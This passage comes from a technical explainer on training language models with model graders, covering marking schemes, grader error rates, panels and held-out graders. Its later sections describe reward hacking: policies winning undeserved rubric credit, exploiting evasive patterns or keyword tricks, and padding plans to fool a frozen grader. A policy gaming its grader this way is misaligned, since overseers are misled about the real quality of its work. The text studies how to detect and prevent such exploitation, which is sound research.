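| Only the problem and the proof | 1.68 | 2.11 | 2.84 |
| Also the reference solution | 1.33 | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| Also the marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Also both | 0.96 | 1.34 | 1.36 |

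The marking scheme helped graders far more than the solution it came from. Adding the solution to the scheme slightly increased the error for five of the six graders in the full comparison, including two of the three shown here. Only o3 did better with both. ProofGrader, the final system, gives o3 both, takes the median of five gradings, and has an average error of 0.93 points.

Without a scheme or a solution, o3 tended to score weak proofs too highly. It gave one proof full marks, but with both documents it found a fatal error and gave the same proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved proofs that looked sophisticated but had fundamental errors.

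These figures probably overstate how much a scheme helps, because the experts had used the same schemes to score the proofs. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its accuracy fell, even when the same model had written the new scheme with the same prompt. Some of the agreement in the table therefore reflects shared decisions about how many points each step deserves. In training, nobody can say which of two reasonable schemes is right, so the policy learns these decisions too.

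Instructions to follow the scheme strictly reduced the average error of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, while o3 did better with flexible instructions. But all three graders ranked proofs of the same problem more accurately with flexible instructions, and for GRPO the ranking matters more than the average error.

Partial credit also helps with ranking. Ma and colleagues' conference slides include a nearly complete proof that experts gave 6 of 7 points. A grader that can only mark proofs right or wrong gives it 0, the same as a worthless attempt. But partial credit is harder to assign than a right-or-wrong verdict. *RefGrader*, a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader of competition proofs, reports that the model reliably detected wrong proofs in a single grading pass but was poor at judging how many points they deserved.

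### Training on marking schemes

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used marking schemes to reward a 4-billion-parameter policy. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes in ProofGrader's format for about 5,000 competition problems. ProofGrader would have been slow and expensive to use, so they chose a much smaller grader, GPT-OSS-20B, and gave it instructions adapted from ProofGrader's.

To choose the instructions, they compared score differences between proofs of the same problem instead of raw scores. For each grader, they subtracted its average score on a problem from its score for each proof, then measured how far the results were from those of human graders. The average error was 1.43 points with flexible instructions and 1.21 with strict ones. By this measure, which is close to what GRPO uses, strict instructions helped this small grader, although they did not help the stronger graders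 in Ma and colleagues' ranking test.

A second test measured the grader's error against Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Showing the grader the reference solution raised the error from 1.19 to 1.26 points, so Qu and colleagues left the solution out. The reference had helped slightly in the research-plan experiment. It may add less to a marking scheme, which is much more detailed than a list of ten short requirements. Both effects are small, and a developer can test before training whether showing the solution helps.

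The policy first learned to copy proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters, and then trained on the marking schemes with 16 attempts per problem.

| Stage | ProofBench | IMO-ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5% | 20.4% | 55.8% |
| After copying | 33.3% | 39.5% | 57.5% |
| After training on marking schemes | 44.9% | 40.0% | 67.5% |

ProofBench is Ma and colleagues' own set of problems, IMO-ProofBench is another test of proofs, and the last test has problems whose final answers a program can check. Copying accounted for almost all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench, while the marking schemes added about 12 points on ProofBench and 10 on the final-answer problems. The gain on final answers is the most convincing because no marking scheme affects that score and the policy hadn't trained on problems that ask only for an answer.

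A team member experienced in assessing AI-written proofs also read a sample of the policy's work and found no clear sign that it had learned to fool the grader used in the tests. Other developers can use the same kind of grading through Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, which includes an optional length penalty.

### Items that name requirements and items that name a route

The table shows two checklists, of five items each, made from the expert's solution in the hospital example. The items on the left describe what the expert did, and those on the right describe what each step was for. The letters show which attempts satisfy each item.

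| The expert's route | Met by | The requirement behind it | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the classifier learned to recognize the scanner | A, C | Attributes the failure to the scanner's effect on the classifier | A, C |
| Points out that most sick patients were scanned on one machine | A | Explains why the classifier worked at one hospital and failed at the other | A, B |
| Gives every scanner the same proportion of sick patients | A | Proposes a test of whether the scanner is the cause | A, C |
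| Retrains the classifier on the rebalanced data | A | Changes the scanner's influence in this test but leaves the signs of disease intact | A, C |
| Tries the retrained classifier at the new hospital | – | Says which result to look at | C |

Some of these judgements are generous. C doesn't state that the scanner is to blame, but its test makes sense only if the scanner might be at fault. A doesn't mention that most sick patients were scanned on one machine, but its remedy relies on something like that being true. With equal weights, the scores and advantages are as follows.

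| Attempt | Score, route | Advantage | Score, requirements | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: even out the scanners and retrain | 0.8 | +1.7 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| B: replace the new hospital's scanner | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| C: image the same patients on both machines | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| D: more analysis would help | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1.3 |

C does well only on the second checklist. It loses credit on the first for leaving out rebalancing and retraining, although its test needs neither. Training with the first checklist therefore makes the policy slightly less likely to propose tests like C's, much as training with a similarity measure would.

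Real rubrics, including those of Goel and colleagues, can have the same problem. One item for the tool-documentation goal requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how humans learn to use tools. Another requires the system to decide when to stop rewriting the documentation based on how well successive versions agree. Both look like the researchers' own choices. The starting policy proposed learning from records of how models used the tools in practice, and Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the trial-and-error item for relying on "passive monitoring rather than active experimentation". Experiments may be preferable for good reasons, such as finding errors that rarely occur in normal use, but an item about finding rare errors would have left the choice of method open.

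Items that state a requirement are harder to grade than items that name the expert's steps. Anyone can check whether a plan retrains the classifier, but deciding whether a test leaves the signs of disease intact takes some understanding of medical imaging. A weak grader may do better with items that name the expert's steps, though it would then reject sound alternatives.

A marking scheme can avoid part of this trade-off by listing more than one approach. For a geometry problem in Qu and colleagues' data, the scheme describes two proofs and awards up to 7 points for either. In the hospital example, a rubric could accept either rebalancing the data or imaging the same patients twice. Listing alternatives makes grading easier, but the rubric covers only those its writer thought of.

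The second checklist also gives B some credit for explaining the failure, even though the explanation is wrong. Giving zero credit to any attempt that blames image quality would fix this, as would a broader rule giving zero credit to any attempt that names the wrong cause. The broader rule is safe only if the expert has established the cause beyond reasonable doubt.

Before training, a developer can look for checklist items that are too narrow by having a second expert solve some of the tasks without seeing the first expert's solutions. If a second solution is sound but fails an item, that item probably describes the first expert's particular method and needs rewriting.

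## Choosing the grader

A person or a model has to apply the similarity scale or checklist to every attempt. The grader can be a human expert, a person without expert knowledge, a model stronger than the policy, a frozen copy of the policy, or a small model trained to grade. These options differ in cost and in consistency, meaning how closely repeated gradings of the same work agree. They also differ in how independent they are of the policy, which matters because a grader that shares the policy's misconceptions will reward them.

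### Human graders

Experts are too slow to supply the rewards for a whole training run. In their study of research plans, Goel and colleagues allowed experts 45 minutes to compare each pair of plans. At that pace, getting one expert opinion on each of the roughly 55,000 plans in one pass of training would take about 20,600 hours and cost about $515,000 at $25 an hour. Training would also have to pause while experts graded each batch.

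Experts also disagree about individual plans. In the same study, three experts compared the plans for each goal, and they were unanimous on only 33 of the 100 goals, 31 in favour of the trained model and 2 against. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of picking the trained model's plan (its overall win rate), they would have been unanimous on about 37% of the goals ($0.7^3 + 0.3^3$). Ties may have lowered the real number, but one expert's verdict apparently did little to predict another's. The average over many goals is much more reliable, so expert time is more useful for checking a grader or a finished policy than for supplying individual rewards.

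Graders without expert knowledge cost less than experts, but still far more than a model. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared such graders with a model at RAND, an American research organization. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays each, and three research assistants who had taken at most introductory biology courses graded 48 answers about biology techniques. GPT-4.1 graded the same work with the same rubrics. The error is the average distance from the experts' scores, in percentage points of the scale.

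| | Essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's error compared with the non-experts' | 3 points lower | 1.5 points lower |
| Cost per non-expert | $300 | $240 |
| Cost of GPT-4.1 | $0.19 | $0.16 |
| Time per non-expert | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Time for GPT-4.1 | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

The difference on essays was statistically significant. The difference on biology was 5.3 points and significant before the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, but it was not significant afterward. With only three people per task, these results are weak evidence that the model was more accurate. The cost difference is much clearer. The non-experts earned their usual $60 an hour, but even at the rates of an online crowd-work platform they would have cost about 400 times as much as GPT-4.1.

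These graders worked from rubrics without a reference solution, and the biology rubrics awarded a point for each required element in an answer. Someone without training can often check for those elements. Deciding whether attempt C in the hospital example is a sound test takes more knowledge, so non-experts would probably do worse on research plans. The main advantage of non-experts is that they didn't learn from the same text as the policy, so they are less likely to share its misconceptions.

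### How wrong verdicts affect learning

Suppose a grader simply accepts or rejects each attempt. Its *false positive rate* $\alpha$ is the share of bad attempts it accepts, and its *false negative rate* $\beta$ is the share of good attempts it rejects. A good attempt then earns an average reward of $1-\beta$, and a bad one earns $\alpha$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so learning depends on the difference in reward between good and bad attempts. If the grader makes random errors, the speed of learning is roughly proportional to $J$. At $J = 0$ the verdicts contain no information, and below zero they favour bad attempts.

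Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two graders on the mathematics test MATH-500. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, so

$$J = 1 - 0 - 0.104 \approx 0.90$$

A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones:

$$J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 \approx 0.50$$

If the errors were random, the policy would learn a little over half as fast from the language model as from the checker.

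False positives are especially harmful on hard tasks, where few attempts are good, and research tasks are usually hard for the policy. If only 10% of attempts are good, the language model correctly accepts 8.4% of all attempts and wrongly accepts 30.2%, so 78% of the attempts it accepts are bad. Good attempts still get higher rewards on average, so the update still points in the right direction. But the many false positives increase the spread of the rewards, and GRPO divides by that spread. In a large group, the difference in advantage between good and bad attempts shrinks to 31% of what a perfect grader would give, compared with 94% for the rule-based checker.

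Experiments with artificial errors broadly support this picture. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the policy scored 20.8 with correct verdicts. With a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that a policy can score nearly as well despite many random errors. The best average reward on programming tasks was 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%, although $J$ fell from 0.9 to 0.4. This tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi mention a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of the questions had their rewards reversed, while a Qwen model still did well at 40%.

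The calculation assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any bad attempt. Errors are worse when the policy can trigger them by writing in a particular way. Suppose a grader for the hospital task accepts any attempt that mentions scanners, even one like B that draws the wrong conclusion. If 1% of bad attempts mention scanners at first and the grader accepts every good attempt, the false positive rate is 1% and $J$ is 0.99. But those bad attempts do well in their groups, so the policy writes more of them. Once every bad attempt mentions scanners, the false positive rate is 100% and $J$ is zero.

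In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained with a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under correct grading. A grader's low error rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The developer also needs to read the wrongly accepted attempts and look for something they have in common.

The grader's error rates should come from the policy's own attempts, because the rates depend on which model wrote the work. Without reference answers, one grader in the survey caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If experts label 50 good and 50 bad attempts and the grader is wrong on 20% of each, the estimate of $J$ is 0.6, give or take about 0.16.

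### How strong a model grader needs to be

A stronger model is the obvious choice for supplying rewards. Grading 55,000 plans would cost about $220 at the price Dev and colleagues paid per essay, though plans with long rubrics would cost several times more. The developer may also depend on a provider that can change or withdraw the model.

Grader strength made a large difference in Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The small grader's result is below the 0.781 that the policy reached when verdicts were random, with both error rates at 50%. If the runs were otherwise comparable, random errors can't explain that result. The small grader's mistakes probably favoured particular kinds of bad programs.

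The evidence on research plans is less clear. Goel and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter policy satisfied 21.7% of checklist items after training with a grader of its own size and 23.3% after training with a 30-billion-parameter grader. They attribute the improvement to the stronger grader, but that run also lasted 200 steps instead of 100, so the extra training could account for the whole difference.

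Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared graders that check a policy's final answer against a reference answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of problems. One set has mostly simple answers, such as numbers. The answers in the other are equations, matrices and similar expressions, which can be written in many equivalent ways. The table gives the policy's average score on mathematics and science tests.

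| Grader | Agreement with humans on disputed answers | Score after training on simple answers | Score after training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Rule-based checker | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

All three graders worked well when the answers were simple. With complex answers, only the strong general-purpose model did, and the small trained grader made the policy worse. Comparing a research plan with an expert's is even harder, so grader strength probably matters at least as much there.

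The agreement figures come from 168 answers on which the rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed, so they exaggerate the checker's weakness. On these answers, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2 of the 93 wrong ones and rejected 6 of the 75 right ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.90.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect grader can do serious damage. The policy probably found answers that the small grader wrongly accepted, since random errors at 83% agreement should only have slowed learning. The test couldn't have revealed this because the disputed answers came from other models. The checker agreed with humans far less often on these answers and still trained a better policy, which is another reason not to choose a grader by its agreement score alone.

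### A copy of the policy, or a grader trained for it

A frozen copy of the policy is always available as a grader and needs no outside provider. This matters to a developer training the strongest model in existence, because no stronger grader exists. A copy is also the least independent choice. It is likely to accept an argument that the policy accepted, so the reference solution has to make up for the lack of independence.

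In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems using several graders, with and without the reference answer. The table shows the average score on five competitions.

| Grader | With the reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Copy of the policy, 1.7 billion parameters | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.2 | 41.9 |
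| Qwen3-32B trained to grade this policy | 43.2 | 43.4 |

The copy produced almost as much improvement as a grader nearly 20 times its size when it had the reference answer, but only about half as much without it. This is good evidence that a reference can compensate for a weak grader, at least when the answer is definite. However, these figures are averages, and the results varied widely between competitions. In one, the policy trained with the copy scored 33.3 and the one trained with the larger model scored 23.3, so a one-point difference between averages means little.

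To train the grader in the last row, the researchers collected 16 attempts per problem from the policy and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-32B on about 18,800 of these attempts, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the label. The grader can repeat GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes. Training it took 128 GPUs.

Training the grader on the policy's own attempts was important. In the runs without reference answers, the policy scored 41.1 and 40.4 with graders trained on the attempts of two other models, slightly below the 41.9 it scored with the untrained Qwen3-32B. The grader's size also mattered. The same kind of training didn't help the 1.7-billion-parameter copy, as the policy scored 37.8 with the trained copy and 38.8 with the untrained one.

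Small trained graders such as PrefBERT need little compute to run and usually give the same text the same score. But specialized training doesn't always make up for limited general ability. On the 168 disputed answers, the general-purpose Qwen3-4B agreed with humans 92.3% of the time, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically to compare answers.

### What agreement with people shows

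Developers often justify a model grader by reporting how closely its grades match people's grades. This evidence supports the grader only for the use the researchers tested.

He-Yueya and colleagues had two doctoral students in computer science rate how similar 60 generated insights were to the real papers' ideas. The rank correlation between the students' average ratings and Gemini 3 Pro's scores was 0.76. This measure is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With only 60 insights, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 0.85.

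The result shows that Gemini 3 Pro ranks insights from many different tasks much as the students do. During training, the grader must rank eight attempts at the same task, which is harder. Gemini 3 Pro also graded only the final test. The correlation is therefore stronger support for the test results than for the reward.

For a more direct check of the improvement, the students and Gemini 3 Pro compared the same 60 insights in pairs, one from the starting model and one from the trained model. The students rated the trained model's insight as closer to the real idea in 89.7% of the pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 71.4%. The improvement therefore wasn't an artifact of the grader, which may have understated it.

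For research plans, Goel and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If two graders agree on a share $p_o$ of the cases and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The majority verdict of three frontier models had a kappa of 0.30 with the majority verdict of the experts. If, for example, the experts and the models each preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they actually agreed on about 71%.

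That is too little to justify relying on the models' verdict about a single plan, but it supports using them to compare two policies over hundreds of goals, where random disagreements average out. The experts often disagreed among themselves, so no grader could have matched them closely. As with the insights, the figure doesn't apply to the grader that supplied the rewards.

### Lenient graders

Leniency is harmless if it raises every score by the same amount, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. For example, the human experts in Goel and colleagues' study gave plans credit for addressing a checklist item even imperfectly. They accepted 73.8% of the items for the starting model's plans and 79.8% for the trained model's. The three frontier models were much stricter, accepting 25.6% and 31.4% on the full machine learning test. The levels are almost 50 points apart, but the improvement is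 about 6 points in both cases.

Leniency does harm when it hides differences between plans. If a grader accepts nine of ten items in every plan, all the plans in a group get the same score and GRPO makes no update. Leniency also does harm when it benefits some bad plans more than others, for example because they sound confident.

To make small graders less lenient, Goel and colleagues had them list a plan's weaknesses before checking any items. This brought their scores closer to those of Claude 4 Sonnet rather than just lowering every score equally, probably because a model is less likely to overlook a flaw in its verdict after writing it down. The researchers also got better-grounded scores by asking which guidelines a plan violated than by asking directly for a verdict or a number.

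Checking the items one at a time may also help weaker graders. On the biology answers in Dev and colleagues' study, separate checks lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error from 26.3% to 15.5% of the scale. The stronger GPT-4.1's error rose slightly, from 12.0% to 14.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. More elaborate changes to the instructions were risky. When a program rewrote the instructions for judging whether a model had complied with a harmful request, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 46.9%. Dev and colleagues suspect the program fitted the instructions too closely to artificial examples. A developer should therefore test any change to the grading prompt on work that experts have already scored.

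### Panels of graders

Combining several graders helps if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine language models on a text-labelling task. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If $k$ graders have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent graders that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

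For nine models this gives $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong labels on those items came from models labelling texts as contradictions when they weren't.

By the same formula, three such models are worth 1.7 independent graders, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. A panel of three therefore gets much of the available benefit, at three times the cost of one grader. The correlation could be higher or lower for grading research, which is quite different from labelling short texts. Weighting the votes more cleverly may not help much. Gupta and Joshi report that better weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting in Kohli's study. Another study found larger benefits, but neither tested a panel as a source of training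 rewards.

Repeated gradings by one model are even less independent. Combining them, as Ma and colleagues did by taking the median of five for proofs, reduces random variation but doesn't remove an error that the model makes every time.

Experts can use disagreements among a panel of graders to find doubtful cases, but if they recheck only those, they will miss mistakes that all the graders share. They should therefore also recheck a random sample of the attempts that the whole panel accepted.

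## Noticing when the model learns to please the grader

During training, the policy keeps changing while the grader usually stays the same. Early on, the policy can raise its score most easily by writing better plans. Once those improvements become harder to find, it can often gain points more easily by exploiting the grader's mistakes. *Over-optimization* is the stage of training when the grader's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

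Learning to please the grader is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that training against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower the scores from a more reliable one. The same thing happened when they skipped training and just picked the highest-scoring of many outputs.

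The training score rises both before and during over-optimization, so developers can't use it to tell when over-optimization begins. To detect that, they need a *held-out grader*, which checks the policy's progress but never supplies rewards.

### Two scores that move apart

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to 1,000 test questions. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5%. The reward on the training tasks averaged 98% in medicine and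 95% in science, so both runs would have looked successful from the training log alone.

The difference in level between two graders means little, because one may be stricter. Suppose the true quality at step $t$ is $q_t$, and the graders give scores of $q_t + b$ and $q_t + c$. The difference between them is $b - c$ at every step, so a fixed bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues point out that the curves could still diverge if the held-out grader's errors change as the policy's style changes.

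They checked only every 20 steps because Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. At that ratio, checking one step's worth of attempts with Sonnet costs about as much as grading 20 steps of training with GPT-4o-mini.

They also tried to make the training grader harder to exploit. At each step, they dropped a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items from the reward, using the same selection for all attempts at a task, so the same trick would not be rewarded every time. In the last 200 steps of the science run, Claude's average score was 57.4% with half of the items dropped and 50.4% with the full rubric. But even with half of the items dropped, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given 67.5%, so dropping items does not replace stopping in time.

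### The research-plan run

Goel and colleagues saw the two scores diverge much sooner when they trained a 30-billion-parameter policy to write research plans. A frozen copy of the policy supplied the rewards, and Claude 4 Sonnet was the held-out grader. Both scores improved until about step 120. After that, the frozen copy's score kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with it.

The researchers could see which qualities were responsible from the graders' lists of violated guidelines. At the start, the most common violation was a lack of specific detail. Both graders rated the plans as increasingly specific until about step 140, but after that only the frozen copy did. When the researchers read plans from late in training, they found more unnecessary details, which may have misled the frozen copy. Claude also rated the plans as increasingly inefficient in cost and effort, while the frozen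 copy rated them as increasingly efficient.

The researchers therefore kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from step 100. The step number doesn't carry over to other runs. They chose step 140 for the policy trained on medical papers and step 200 for two smaller policies, each time based on how Claude scored the policy on goals outside the training set.

Stopping training at step 100 did not prevent the rise in cost. Human experts preferred this checkpoint's plans overall to the starting model's, but considered them more feasible in only 36.4% of cases. A total score can keep improving while one quality gets worse, so a developer should track each quality separately.

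The held-out grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, wasn't an ideal choice either. It agreed with the majority of the experts on which plan was better only 50.0% of the time, compared with 73.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75.3% for GPT-5. The curves were based on grades for individual checklist items, and on those all three models agreed only weakly with the experts. The plans stopped improving at step 120 by Claude's grades, but experts might have put that point earlier or later. The researchers couldn't have known this during training, because they ran the expert study only once, at the end. Another developer can avoid the problem by having experts grade a small sample first and choosing the held-out grader that agrees with them best.

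### Which points the policy gains by fooling the grader

Two curves show that something has gone wrong but not what the policy is doing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at individual rubric items instead. Every 25 steps, they took the items that the training grader accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. They then had three frontier models grade the same items. If $w_k$ is the weight of a newly accepted item and $u_k$ is 1 when all three models reject it and 0 otherwise, the share of undeserved new credit is

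$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, u_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Late in the medical run, about two of every three points the policy gained were for something it hadn't done. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and didn't rise. These figures are conservative because an item counts as undeserved only if all three models reject it.

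The grader made three kinds of mistakes, each in about a third of the cases: it accepted an answer that met only part of an item, assumed something the answer didn't state, or accepted a different claim on the same topic. In the hospital example, one checklist item requires a test that changes the scanner's influence *and* leaves the signs of disease intact. A lenient grader might accept any plan that changes the scanner. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so a developer can look for them in a sample of gradings before training starts. Splitting items that contain an "and" should prevent some of these mistakes.

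A stronger grader doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. A length limit like Goel and colleagues' prevents some of this. But a held-out grader that uses the training rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out, so the developer should also have it compare whole answers without the rubric.

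Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers, and measured how probable the policy found those same answers without the rubric. For an answer $o$ to a question $x$ with rubric $C$, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)$$

averaged over tokens, answers and questions. It is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers more probable. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four of their main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' score peaked. The training grader's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated when to stop.

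This check takes few resources, but a margin of 100 steps is too coarse for a run like the one on research plans, which had to stop at step 100. It could still be useful in longer runs, between checks that take more.

### Predicting the first exploit before training

Some failures are crude enough to predict. If a grader sometimes accepts an evasive answer, like D in the hospital example, training could teach the policy to give evasive answers almost every time.

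Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, estimate this risk from two measurements. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's attempts that follow a particular empty or evasive pattern, and $f$ the share of such attempts that the grader accepts. If the policy writes $N$ attempts per training step, the pattern earns on average

$$N \cdot p \cdot f$$

rewards per step. The researchers call this number the pattern's *exposure*. With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that makes up 1% of attempts and that the grader accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of

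$$256 \times 0.01 \times 0.6 \approx 1.5$$

If the policy writes the pattern 2% of the time, the exposure is 3.1.

They tested the prediction in 36 main training runs on mathematics problems, using seven graders and 14 patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that fit the pattern, were wrong, and were accepted by the grader had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the grader's acceptance rate would have been right in 6 runs, and those based only on the policy's habits in 2. So a smaller flaw in a grader can ruin a run, while the worst flaw may do no harm if the policy never writes anything that triggers it.

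In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. The pattern in the example would fall below this level at 1% of attempts and above it at 2%. But 1.92 isn't a safe limit, partly because each run lasted only 300 steps. The patterns that took hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. A pattern with an exposure of 1.5 collects about 460 rewards in 300 steps even if it never becomes more common, so it could well take hold in a longer run. In three additional runs, a pattern with a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46 took over after another one had already succeeded. A pattern can displace the dominant one if the grader accepts it more often and the policy keeps producing it.

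Blocking one pattern doesn't solve the problem either. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern that had originally become dominant. A different pattern became dominant instead, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other.

### Why exploitation took hold only on hard tasks

Lyu and colleagues trained on a set of hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, and the arithmetic of GRPO can explain why.

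Suppose the grader accepts a share $q$ of the attempts in a group. The mean reward is then $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

In the first ten steps, the exploitable graders accepted about 20% of attempts at hard problems and 64% of attempts at easy ones. Because acceptance was rarer on hard problems, an accepted attempt had an advantage of about 2.0 there, compared with 0.75 on easy problems, whether or not it deserved to be accepted.

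A pattern that the grader accepts with probability $f$ has an average advantage of

$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For the pattern with a 60% acceptance rate, this is +1.0 on the hard problems and −0.08 on the easy ones. On easy problems, honest attempts succeed more often than the evasive answer, so training slightly discourages the evasive answer even though the grader usually accepts it.

Research tasks usually resemble the hard problems. A developer can limit the number of very hard tasks and also give partial credit, so that an honest attempt with some merit scores higher than an empty one. If the grader gives partial scores, the developer can compare the average score of attempts that show the pattern with that of ordinary attempts, instead of using the acceptance rate.

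The evidence comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, on problems with whole-number answers. The patterns also appeared in only 19 of about 175,000 attempts by the original policy, so the researchers had to teach them through supervised fine-tuning before the main training. In most runs, a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained such patterns. In six later runs, the share was under 4%, and the researchers could still identify the first exploited pattern from exposure every time.

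A developer can measure exposure only for patterns that somebody has thought of. The superfluous detail in Goel and colleagues' plans would be hard to define as a pattern because it is a matter of degree. Measuring exposure is still worthwhile because it takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 attempts, about 5% of the number in one training run, to estimate how often the policy wrote each pattern.

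### Updating the grader during training

When the scores diverge, a developer can stop training, or correct the training grader and continue. Ye and Benton studied how to correct the grader when the developer has a good expert with little time. Their policy, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, read a proposal for an alignment research project and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that could be done in about a week. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing, all from past participants in two research training programmes.

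A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the expert. Without a reference solution, it wrote a detailed critique of each plan and then scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 represented a median alignment researcher's work. The cheap grader that supplied most of the rewards was Haiku 4.5 itself.

To find out how much improvement was possible, they first let the expert grade every attempt. This took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the expert's score by 18 points. The table shows how much of this gain the other methods achieved.

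| Source of the rewards | Expert gradings needed | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | All | 100% |
| Cheap grader alone | Only to decide when to stop | 39% |
| Cheap grader with updated rubrics | About a thirtieth | About 35% |
| Cheap grader fine-tuned on the expert's written feedback | About a tenth | 100% |

Training on the grader's scores alone improved the plans by about 7 points. Even this gain depended on the expert, who checked samples every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the last checkpoint before the plans got worse.

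The version with rubrics worked as a loop:

1. The expert grades a set of new attempts.
2. A strong model reads ten of these gradings, along with the cheap grader's own, and writes a rubric meant to bring the cheap grader closer to the expert. It does this ten times, and the developer keeps the three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the cheap grader's average score under these rubrics.
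4. The expert grades about 100 new attempts.
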